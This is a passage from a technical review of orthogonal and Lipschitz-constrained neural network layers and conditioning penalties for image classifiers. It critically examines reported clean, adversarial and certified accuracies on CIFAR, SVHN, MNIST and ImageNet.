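| | Orthogonality only | 80.34% | 69.27% | 53.21% | 52.60% |
| | Full Parseval | 80.19% | 73.41% | 58.86% | 39.56% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 98.38% | 97.04% | 92.71% | 88.11% |
| | Orthogonality only | 97.91% | 97.55% | 93.73% | 89.09% |
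| | Full Parseval | 98.13% | 97.86% | 93.55% | 88.47% |

The largest gain is on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB, where the full method raises robust accuracy by 10.8 points. Orthogonality accounts for 5.35 of those points, and the other 5.44 come from the weighted averages, which do not affect conditioning. At 33 dB, orthogonality alone lowers robust accuracy relative to the ordinary network by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100.

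Adding adversarial training gives mixed results. On CIFAR-100, the full method is ahead by 2.2 points at 40 dB but behind by 12.2 points at 33 dB. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks differ by less than a point at both strengths. Cisse and colleagues write that Parseval networks beat ordinary ones on clean images from every dataset, but their table shows the ordinary network slightly ahead on SVHN. On attacked SVHN images, the gains are about a point or less.

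The experimental set-up weakens the evidence for Parseval networks in two ways. First, gains measured only under FGSM may come from gradient masking, and the adversarially trained networks were tested on the same one-step attack they were trained on. Second, Cisse and colleagues list weight decay, batch normalization and dropout as defaults for the ordinary networks, but for the Parseval networks they describe only the choice of β. Batch normalization rescales every channel by its measured spread, which changes both the spectral norm and κ of the combined layer. If only one group used it, the difference in accuracy is not due to orthogonality alone.

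Cisse and colleagues also measured how conditioning affects activations inside a network. In fully connected networks with hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, they counted how many dimensions capture 99% of the variation in a layer's activations. In the fourth layer, the figure was 0.5% of the dimensions for the ordinary network (about ten, the same as the number of classes) and 56% for the Parseval network. Conditioning therefore does prevent the collapse that small singular values cause. But adversarial training also made the network more robust, and the figure for that network was only 0.4%, so a network can evidently resist FGSM even when its activations vary along very few dimensions.

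### From a Lipschitz constant of 1 to a certificate

When every layer is exactly orthogonal and every activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the network's Lipschitz constant L is at most 1. The guaranteed distance margin/(√2 L) is then at least margin/√2, so a perturbation δ cannot change the predicted class if

‖δ‖ < margin/√2

A single forward pass gives the margin and therefore the certified radius. For the usual ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), an image counts towards certified accuracy if the network classifies it correctly with a margin above 0.2.

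The formula contains no κ and no small singular values, and a network can satisfy the cap with singular values far below 1. Small singular values still matter because they limit how large the margin can be. Suppose the last layer of a two-class network has the weight matrix diag(1, 1). The input (0, 1) has a margin of 1 and a certified radius of 0.707, which is exactly its distance from the nearest tie. If the matrix is instead diag(1, 0.5), the spectral norm is still 1, but κ rises from 1 to 2. The margin of the same input falls to 0.5 and its certified radius to 0.354. The input (1, 0) keeps its radius of 0.707, so the worse-conditioned matrix reduces the certificates for one class without increasing them for the other.

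This loss compounds with depth. If ten layers each shrink the direction that separates two classes to 0.8 of its length, the scores change along that direction at only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the permitted rate. An image must then be about nine times as far from the boundary to get the same certificate.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, identified this problem in the gradients backpropagated during training. A layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can shorten a gradient but never lengthen it, so the reductions accumulate across layers. They concluded that a good Lipschitz network should preserve gradient length at every layer, which for a square weight matrix means being orthogonal. Li and colleagues extended the idea to convolutions. They report that networks using an earlier method, which only rescales each convolution to a spectral norm of at most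 1, tend to lose expressive power during training because singular values vanish.

Orthogonal weights preserve a vector's length, but ReLU can shorten it. Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the entries into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the entries, so the length stays the same. With groups of two, for example, (−3, 1) becomes (1, −3). They proved that networks with GroupSort and suitably constrained weights can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 certificates, and that such results exist only for networks with a single output.

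The argument supports preserving the directions that distinguish classes, but κ = 1 is stricter because it requires a layer to scale all directions equally. A classifier has to discard most directions at some layer, and shrinking a direction that is irrelevant to the class does not reduce the margin. But a designer does not know in advance which directions are irrelevant, so preserving all of them for as long as possible is a sensible default.

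### Building an orthogonal layer

Most constructions let training adjust an unconstrained matrix and apply a formula that turns it into an orthogonal one. The simplest formula to follow is the block reflector of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. It starts from a tall matrix V with m rows and n columns, where n is smaller than m and the columns are linearly independent. The layer's weight matrix is

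W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the column space of V. Any input x is the sum of Px, which lies in that space, and x − Px, which is perpendicular to it. Since W = I − 2P, the output is Wx = (x − Px) − Px. The layer leaves x − Px unchanged and reverses Px, so W preserves the length of every input.

In the smallest example, V is a single column with entries 1 and 1. Then VᵀV = 2, every entry of P is 1/2, and W has zeros on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere. It maps (3, 1) to (−1, −3), and both vectors have length √10. Training can change V freely because the formula gives an orthogonal W for any V with independent columns. But V must not be square, since P would then be the identity and W would be −I regardless of V's entries.

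For convolutions, where an orthogonal filter matrix is not enough, Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform across the image positions. In Fourier space, a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency, which mixes only the channels. The procedure is:

1. Transform the input and the unconstrained filters V.
2. At each frequency, compute the block reflector from the transformed V.
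3. Multiply the transformed input by it.
4. Transform the result back into an image.

The Fourier transform preserves relative norms, and every matrix applied between the transform and its inverse is orthogonal, so the whole operation is orthogonal. To reduce wrap-around at the edges, Lai and colleagues pad the image with zeros and trim the output, which slightly reduces its norm.

The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, brought to convolutions, also works frequency by frequency. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives the version for a square matrix. From an unconstrained M, form A = Mᵀ − M, then compute

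Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For every vector z, Az is perpendicular to z, so z + Az and z − Az have the same length. Q maps z + Az to z − Az and therefore preserves length. In two dimensions, A is determined by a single number a, and Q is a rotation by twice the arctangent of a, so a = 1 gives a quarter turn.

Skew orthogonal convolutions use the same A but take its matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is also orthogonal. Each further term requires applying the filter once more, so the layer computes only the first few. It has to recompute them for every image, which makes the trained network slower. Truncating the series also leaves an error, and Lai and colleagues warn that the resulting layer may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. They also found that the iterative matrix square root in layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) failed to give an orthogonal layer from some starting weights.

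Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) builds orthogonal convolutions without using Fourier space. Li and colleagues construct a large filter from small steps, each of which splits the channels at every pixel into two perpendicular parts and shifts one part by a pixel. Splitting and shifting both preserve length, so any chain of these steps does too. Alternating horizontal and vertical shifts gives a two-dimensional filter, but this method cannot produce every orthogonal filter. They also proved that the set of orthogonal convolutions is made up of disconnected pieces. In one dimension, with filters three pixels wide and 64 channels, there are 258 pieces. Gradient descent cannot jump between them because it moves continuously. Li and colleagues therefore double the number of channels, since a single piece of the larger set can represent every convolution that BCOP produces with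 the original number of channels.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) remove learned spatial filters. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around preserves every image's length only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Their layers therefore rotate the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shift some of the rotated channels by a pixel, and rotate back. They also remove the unconstrained matrix. Each update multiplies the current orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small A, which a few terms of the series approximate accurately because A is small. Rounding and truncation errors accumulate, so they reset all singular values to 1 after every pass over the data. The method adds at most five matrix multiplications per update, which made networks with billions of parameters practical.

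### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy is calculated without running an attack, so a weak attack cannot inflate it. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report. AOL stands for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers, which keep singular values at or below 1 but do not require them to equal 1. BRONet is the block reflector network of Lai and colleagues.

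| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Skew orthogonal, 20 layers | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

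The best network classifies 92.7% of clean images correctly, and 81.7% provably stay correct under perturbations of size up to 36/255. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, only 2.1 points higher, but the certified network was also trained on synthetic images. Without them, the best clean accuracy is 85.0%, which is 9.8 points below the WideResNet. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.50%, 6.8 points above even the 92.7% network.

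On CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many training images, the gap is wider. LipNeXt reaches 57.4% without synthetic images and 63.6% with them, compared with 79.70% for the ordinary network that Cisse and colleagues trained in 2017. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. Ordinary networks have exceeded 75% clean accuracy since about 2015. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and two million synthetic images, reaches 40.7% certified accuracy, only half a point below the much larger LipNeXt, which used no synthetic images.

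These certificates cover small perturbations. The budget of 36/255 is less than a third of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and a perturbation that shifts every colour value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm twelve times as large. Certified accuracy at 36/255 is therefore not comparable with AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞. At 108/255, the radius in the table closest to the usual ℓ2 budget, the best network certifies 55.8%. More data should raise these figures, but slowly; Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points.

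A certificate also depends on a correct Lipschitz constant. The power method, which estimates a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one program that uses this method. Researchers exploited the program's flaws to make it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. Exactly orthogonal layers don't need this estimate, but low-precision arithmetic can still disturb them.

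### The price of κ = 1 and the price of the cap

The gap in clean accuracy combines the effects of two restrictions, because these networks have both κ = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Trockman and Kolter's comparison has the same limitation. They trained a small residual network with plain convolutions, then with orthogonal ones, keeping an orthogonal final part in both. Clean accuracy fell from 89.22% to 80.05%, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 36/255 rose from 68.20% to 69.90%. The orthogonal convolutions also made it possible to certify robustness. Because the plain convolutions had no cap on their Lipschitz constant, the experiment does not show which restriction lowered clean accuracy.

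Lai and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of κ. They kept the network design, loss and set of synthetic images the same and changed only the type of convolution. With block reflectors, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 was 78.3%. With convolutions whose spectral norm they only penalised, these were 86.7% and 78.1%. SLL, another capped design that does not require orthogonality, reached 85.6% and 76.8%. The other orthogonal layers ranged from 85.4% to 86.7% on clean images, but memory limits forced Lai and colleagues to use fewer layers for several of them. In this comparison, requiring κ = 1 in addition to the cap does not measurably reduce accuracy and may improve it slightly.

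Their ImageNet results are consistent with this. Replacing a learned, capped downsampling layer with one that preserves length raised clean accuracy from 47.8% to 48.8% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 36.6% to 37.1%. Also changing the convolutions to block reflectors raised them to 49.3% and 37.6%. These differences are small, but clean accuracy should have fallen if the restriction wasted capacity.

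In practice, however, the capped layers are closer to orthogonal than their definitions require. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, found that training drives the weights of their AOL layers close to orthogonality, although the formula allows any singular values up to 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report the same for SLL and a third design. This fits the margin argument, since singular values near 1 in every useful direction help a capped network reach large margins. The comparisons are therefore mostly between κ = 1 and κ near 1, and do not show how a badly conditioned network with the same cap would perform.

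Orthogonal layers are not always the most accurate way to satisfy a Lipschitz bound. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) ranks several layer types by accuracy over many comparisons, with 1 as the best possible rank. Orthogonal layers had an average rank of 3.42, about the same as SLL at 3.43. Sandwich layers, which constrain the weights and the activation together instead of making each matrix orthogonal, averaged 2.02, a statistically significant lead. Designs that keep the Lipschitz bound but give up κ = 1 may therefore gain some clean accuracy.

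Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that the cap need not change any of a network's predictions, because dividing the network's scores by its Lipschitz constant is enough to satisfy it. They also trained an orthogonal network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them, so orthogonal weights do not stop a network from drawing very complicated boundaries.

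The cap makes the standard cross-entropy loss less effective. Under it, the score of a two-class network cannot exceed the image's distance from the boundary. An image at distance 0.5 gets a score of at most 0.5, which the loss converts to a probability of only 62%. Training therefore keeps enlarging the margins of images already classified correctly and neglects difficult ones. Multiplying the scores by 20 inside the loss raises that probability above 99.99%, so training can concentrate on misclassified images. With this factor tuned, a small orthogonal network by Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout, though the added accuracy comes with smaller certificates.

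This also explains an apparent conflict with *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which found that the best Lipschitz-capped networks tend to underfit their training data. A network that can fit every label may still be unable to give every image a wide margin. Because of that limit, Lai and colleagues designed their loss to stop rewarding increases in an image's margin once it is wide enough, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

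Training for larger margins can greatly reduce clean accuracy, as the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt shows. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained it once for a radius of 36/255 and once for a radius of 1, with orthogonal weights and the same cap both times. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 57.0% with the smaller radius and 41.0% with the larger one, where certified accuracy at radius 1 was 22.4%. The 16-point difference in clean accuracy comes from the training settings, chiefly the target radius, and is far larger than any difference that Lai and colleagues found between orthogonal layers and layers that are only capped.

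## Conditioning penalties in small networks

Exactly orthogonal layers fix every singular value at 1. A looser approach adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as a layer becomes worse conditioned. Singh and colleagues penalised each weight matrix for departing from orthogonality. Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, designed a penalty that is zero whenever all the singular values are equal, whatever their size. Both groups trained small networks on 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images and published enough results to check whether robustness varies with the condition number κ.

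### A penalty on departures from orthogonality

For each layer, Singh and colleagues add the following term to the classification loss:

λ(WᵀW − I)

Here W is the layer's weight matrix after normalization, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As written, the term is a matrix and not a number, so it cannot be part of a loss. The natural reading is that they sum the squares of its entries. Without the normalization, and for a matrix with no more columns than rows, that sum is

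(σ₁² − 1)² + (σ₂² − 1)² + …

The penalty is zero only when every singular value equals 1, so it pulls both the spectral norm and the condition number κ towards 1. A gain in robustness could come from either change. Parseval training reduces essentially the same quantity, but in a separate update after each gradient step.

The normalization complicates this, because Singh and colleagues call W "l2-normalized" without saying what they normalize. If they scale each column to length 1, the penalty measures only how far the columns are from being perpendicular. The matrix diag(10, 1), whose κ is 10, then becomes the identity and has zero penalty. Scaling the whole matrix to Frobenius norm 1 would make even less sense, because the diagonal of WᵀW would then sum to 1, and WᵀW could not equal I if W had more than one column.

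They set λ separately for each layer by watching the penalty during training, and gave layers with a higher κ a larger λ. They also checked validation accuracy, since too large a λ reduces it. They stress that they did not tune λ on adversarial accuracy, which counts in the experiment's favour, but they do not give the values they chose.

The data are MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format. Each dataset has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. One network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, followed by two fully connected layers. The other is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The filters of the first convolutional layer form a 25 × 32 matrix. Its 32 columns cannot all be perpendicular in 25 dimensions, so the penalty on that layer cannot reach zero.

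### What the penalty gained under FGSM

The table gives the results for the convolutional network on MNIST. Budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| | Ordinary | Penalty | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest κ of any layer | 17.56 | 3.73 | 121.78 | 23.49 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.16% | 99.16% | 99.17% | 99.07% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 94.86% | 96.43% | 97.52% | 97.68% |
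| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 79.12% | 87.59% | 95.27% | 96.56% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 48.04% | 67.53% | 93.52% | 96.78% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 19.03% | 38.47% | 92.12% | 97.41% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 5.80% | 14.84% | 90.08% | 97.87% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 2.38% | 2.76% | 87.29% | 97.90% |

The penalty alone cut the highest κ from 17.56 to 3.73 without reducing clean accuracy. It raised accuracy under FGSM by 8.5 points at a budget of 0.1 and by more than 19 points at 0.15 and 0.2, but by only 0.4 points at 0.3. The gains were smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy at 0.1 rose from 21.28% to 27.40% and both networks were almost always wrong at 0.3. Clean accuracy on this dataset fell by 0.2 points for the convolutional network and 0.5 points for the fully connected one.

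Accuracy gains in percentage points depend heavily on the attack budget. A more informative measure is how much larger a budget the attacker needs to reduce the penalized network to the ordinary network's accuracy. The table below gives this extra budget, interpolated from the published figures. The starting budget is 0.1 for the convolutional networks and 0.05 for the fully connected ones, which are easier to fool.

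| Data and network | Highest κ, ordinary | Highest κ, penalty | Reduction in κ | Extra budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 17.56 | 3.73 | 4.7-fold | 21% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 995.70 | 251.19 | 4.0-fold | 21% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 15.94 | 5.63 | 2.8-fold | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 513.33 | 49.01 | 10.5-fold | 18% |

The penalty had much the same effect everywhere, although the reductions in κ and its final values were very different. On MNIST, one network finished with a κ of 3.7 and the other with 251, and both gained 21%. On Fashion-MNIST, a tenfold reduction in κ brought no larger gain than a threefold one. If lower κ caused the gains, a larger reduction should bring a larger gain, at least on the same data. It seems more likely that the penalty modestly increased the margin relative to how fast the scores change in every network,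 perhaps by reducing spectral norms. Singh and colleagues report neither spectral norms nor margins, and do not compare their penalty with simpler ones.

They also give an example of how the penalty changes a network's behaviour. In an ill-conditioned layer, moving an input a long way along the direction of the smallest singular value can have little effect on the output. They moved an image of a zero 20 units along this direction. The longest possible MNIST image has length 28, so the change is large and plainly visible. The ordinary network still classified the image as a zero with a confidence of 0.999, while the penalized network's confidence fell to 0.105. After they clipped the pixels to the valid range, the confidences were 0.916 and 0.454 respectively.

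Singh and colleagues consider the penalized network's uncertainty more sensible, and for an image this distorted they may be right. But the example shows a network becoming more sensitive to a direction that used to have little effect on its output. Raising a small singular value has this effect, which doesn't obviously protect against small perturbations.

### Iterative and black-box attacks

FGSM alone is weak evidence, so Singh and colleagues also used the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start, with a step size of 0.025. They also ran a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only query the network for labels. The attacker starts with 150 test images, generates more, labels them by querying the network, and trains a substitute with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute to produce the adversarial images. The results below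 are all for the convolutional network.

| Attack and budget | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, penalty | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, 0.025 | 94.33% | 96.22% | 47.37% | 52.87% |
| Iterative, 0.05 | 85.75% | 91.73% | 28.16% | 34.30% |
| Iterative, 0.1 | 20.47% | 46.35% | 1.72% | 3.06% |
| Iterative, 0.15 | 0.70% | 3.22% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Black-box, 0.1 | 98.17% | 98.40% | 78.58% | 81.61% |
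| Black-box, 0.2 | 94.81% | 96.24% | 57.70% | 64.53% |
| Black-box, 0.3 | 82.56% | 87.52% | 35.05% | 43.19% |

The gain of almost 26 points on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 is the largest in the paper. It makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the penalty's effect, since masking tends to help against one-step attacks but not iterative ones. The black-box gains also make masking less likely, because that attack does not use the target's gradients. However, the black-box attack is weak. At a budget of 0.3, it leaves the ordinary network with 82.56% accuracy on MNIST, while direct FGSM leaves 2.38%.

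The iterative attack's actual budgets are probably larger than stated. At 0.025, it does slightly more damage on both datasets than FGSM does at 0.05, which is hard to explain on nearly linear networks. At that setting the attack takes two steps of 0.025, which add up to 0.05 unless the result is clipped to the budget. This would affect both networks alike, so the comparison between them is still valid.

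Singh and colleagues define white-box attacks as those by someone who knows the architecture and training data and can train a model of the same kind to generate adversarial examples. If they mean this literally, the attacker uses the gradients of that copy, not of the network under test, and the true robust accuracies could be lower than reported.

### Adversarial training raised κ

In the same experiments, adversarial training made the networks far more robust to FGSM but worsened their conditioning. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy at a budget of 0.3 from 2.38% to 87.29%, and the highest κ from 17.56 to 121.78. The penalized network had a κ of 3.73 but an accuracy of only 2.76%, so ranking it and the adversarially trained network by κ would put the less robust one first.

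κ rose in all four cases:

| Data and network | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 17.56 | 121.78 | 23.49 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 995.70 | 1,192.47 | 14.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 15.94 | 114.30 | 23.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 513.33 | 875.87 | 26.48 |

Singh and colleagues do not comment on this. They treat the table as evidence that their penalty lowers κ, which it does in every row. But the adversarial-training column shows that a network can resist FGSM without low condition numbers, and that adversarial training changes something that matters much more than κ. This is consistent with the product bound, since a high κ does not prove that a network is fragile, but it fits poorly with the hypothesis that ill-conditioned weights are one of the causes of adversarial examples.

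When the penalty is added to adversarial training, κ and robustness are again only loosely connected. For the fully connected network on MNIST, κ fell 80-fold, from 1,192.47 to 14.88. FGSM accuracy at a budget of 0.1 rose from 33.62% to 44.46%, which corresponds to an extra budget of about 12%. Without adversarial training, the fourfold reduction in κ corresponded to an extra budget of 21%.

The evidence that the adversarially trained networks are robust is limited. Singh and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 but tested the fully connected networks only up to 0.15, where the adversarially trained one had just 6.89% accuracy on MNIST. They also did not test any adversarially trained network with an iterative attack. They do not name the attack they trained on, but it was probably FGSM, a one-step attack, and training on such attacks often gives no protection against stronger ones. In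 *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on a one-step attack. At a budget of 16/255, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under that attack but only 1.5% under the iterative version. The finding that adversarial training raises κ therefore rests on networks that are known to resist only FGSM. Still, if the conditioning argument is right, an ill-conditioned network should be vulnerable to small perturbations of any kind, including FGSM's.

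### Accuracy that rises with the budget

The convolutional network trained on MNIST with both the penalty and adversarial training has an accuracy under attack of 96.56% at a budget of 0.1 and 97.90% at 0.3. Accuracy that rises with the attack budget is a warning sign of gradient masking. The true robust accuracy at 0.3 is at most 96.56% and may be far lower.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, lists a check for this among its most basic ones, and the combined network failed it. The guide also warns against testing only with the attack used in training and against relying on FGSM alone, the only attack Singh and colleagues used to test the network.

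Kurakin and colleagues described a likely mechanism called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on such images can learn to recognize the change and infer the label from it. Larger perturbations are easier to recognize, so accuracy can rise with the budget. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes the effect as higher accuracy on larger perturbations than on smaller ones. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappears under iterative attacks and under attacks that do not use the true label. They also found leaked labels in an earlier MNIST network trained with FGSM, mostly at a budget of 0.3, but in only 79 of 10,000 test images.

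*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a more drastic failure during one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass over the data, while the network continued to resist the FGSM attack used in training. In a closer study of the collapse, the cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0 within 100 batches, so FGSM no longer perturbed images in a useful direction. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. A short iterative test would therefore also not have been enough to show that the combined network was robust.

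The published figures don't show which of these failures occurred or how serious it was. Adversarial training without the penalty shows no such sign, since accuracy falls steadily from 97.52% to 87.29% as the budget grows. The combined network also behaves normally on Fashion-MNIST, where its accuracy falls from 77.13% at a budget of 0.05 to 44.54% at 0.3, 3 points above adversarial training alone. The corresponding lead on MNIST, 10.6 points, is the most impressive gain from combining the two methods but also the least trustworthy.

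### Replacing κ with a smoother target

An orthogonality penalty constrains more than κ, because it also fixes the scale of the weights. Penalizing κ directly would leave the scale free, but Nenov and colleagues give two reasons why κ is a poor training target. First, κ is discontinuous, and gradient descent needs a function that changes smoothly. The matrix diag(1, t) has κ = 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero, but at t = 0 only one non-zero singular value is left and κ drops to 1. Second, every matrix with a single non-zero singular value has κ = 1, even though it erases all but one direction of its input, so minimizing κ could reward a useless layer.

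Their substitute for a matrix S is

r(S) = ½ ‖S‖₂² − (1/2ν) ‖S‖F²

where ‖S‖₂ is the spectral norm, ν is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, and ‖S‖F² is the sum of the squared singular values. r(S) is therefore half the gap between the largest squared singular value and the average one. It is never negative, and for a non-zero matrix it is zero only if all ν singular values are equal. For singular values 3, 2 and 1, it is ½ · 9 − ⅙ · 14, or about 2.17. The rank-one matrix diag(1, 0), which has a perfect κ, gets r = 0.25.

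When the largest singular value is unique, the gradient is

∇r(S) = σmax u vᵀ − S/ν

Here v is the unit input direction that S stretches most, and u is the unit direction to which S maps it. The first term affects only the largest singular value, while the second affects all of them in proportion to their size. A gradient step of size η therefore multiplies the largest singular value by 1 + η/ν − η and each of the others by 1 + η/ν. With η = 0.1 and singular values 3, 2 and 1, the factors are 0.933 and 1.033. The new values are 2.8, 2.07 and 1.03, and κ falls from 3 to 2.71. After four such steps, the first two values are both about 2.28 and κ is 2.

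Nenov and colleagues prove that a small enough step on the penalty alone always reduces κ if the largest singular value is unique. In training, the classification loss also influences each step and can increase κ.

Although the penalty r favors full-rank matrices, its gradient, like the Parseval update, cannot restore a direction that the layer already maps to zero. Starting from diag(1, 0), for example, gradient descent on r shrinks the remaining singular value toward zero.

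Unlike κ, r depends on scale. Dividing all the weights by 10 divides r by 100, so training can lower r just by shrinking the weights. Nenov and colleagues prove that κ(S) ≤ exp(ν r(S)/σmin²), where σmin is the smallest non-zero singular value. Dividing by σmin² corrects for scale, but the bound is very loose. In the example above, κ is 3 and the bound is 665.

Each small step on r reduces the sum of the squared singular values unless they are all equal. In the example, the sum falls from 14 to 13.2. In large layers, the penalty mainly reduces whichever singular value is currently largest, which is also how one would reduce the spectral norm. If ν is 784, as in the experiment below, a step of size 0.1 reduces the largest singular value by 10% and raises the others by about 0.01%. As with the orthogonality penalty, any benefit could come from a smaller Lipschitz constant. Schotthöfer and colleagues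 later proposed a penalty with the same aim, R(S), which acts on the small core matrix of a low-rank layer.

### Noisy digits

Nenov and colleagues tested r on a small MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons, penalizing only the first weight matrix. After training, they added Gaussian noise to the test images and measured its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). At an SNR of 1 the noise is as strong as the image, and at 0.5 it is stronger. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with Tikhonov regularization, better known as weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights regardless of κ.

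| Penalty | λ | κ of first layer | No noise | SNR 1 | SNR 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.12 | 98.42% | 93.80% | 71.91% |
| r(S) | 0.001 | 9.43 | 98.38% | 91.72% | 62.51% |
| r(S) | 0.01 | 4.62 | 98.11% | 91.95% | 63.61% |
| r(S) | 0.1 | 1.45 | 96.77% | 93.68% | 74.27% |
| r(S) | 1 | 1.53 | 96.50% | 92.61% | 84.25% |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | 56.43 | 98.31% | 94.34% | 74.24% |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 242.39 | 98.25% | 94.83% | 76.94% |
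| Weight decay | 0.1 | 4,044.34 | 98.15% | 95.10% | 78.67% |
| Weight decay | 1 | 4,020.47 | 97.68% | 95.02% | 82.79% |

Only the strongest penalties improved accuracy under heavy noise, although Nenov and colleagues conclude more generally that better-conditioned models start to outperform the others as noise increases. Reducing κ from 43 to 9.43 or 4.62 lowered accuracy under heavy noise from 71.9% to about 63%. With λ = 0.1, accuracy was slightly higher than without a penalty, at 74.3%, and with λ = 1 it reached 84.3%. Under moderate noise, none of the penalized networks beat the unpenalized one. Clean accuracy fell with every increase in λ, by a total of 1.9 points, which more than doubled the error rate from 1.58% to 3.50%.

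The last two rows for r(S) are the hardest to explain by κ. The two networks have almost the same κ, 1.45 and 1.53, yet the one with the slightly worse κ is 10 points more accurate under heavy noise. Something other than conditioning must have changed between them. The size of the weights is an obvious candidate because r also penalizes scale, but the paper does not report weight sizes.

The results for weight decay support this suspicion. Weight decay made conditioning much worse, with κ above 4,000 at the two highest settings, but accuracy under heavy noise rose with each increase in λ, reaching 82.8%. At that setting the network was 1.5 points behind the best one trained with r(S) under heavy noise, but 1.2 points ahead on clean images and 2.4 points ahead under moderate noise. For the three smaller values of λ, weight decay also did better than r(S) under heavy noise. Nenov and colleagues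 acknowledge that weight decay does better under moderate noise but regard the high κ as a sign of potential numerical instability. The high κ did no visible harm in this experiment. They report one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Random noise and adversarial changes

Nenov and colleagues did not test their networks against adversarial attacks, and accuracy under random noise is a poor substitute for robust accuracy. An adversarial perturbation points in the most harmful direction, while random noise is spread over all directions, so little of it lies in that one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d input values, random noise must typically be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change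 the label. The same holds for other classifiers if the boundary between classes is nearly flat around the input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and √784 = 28. By this rule, random noise as long as the image itself is about as hard to withstand as an adversarial perturbation 3.6% as long.

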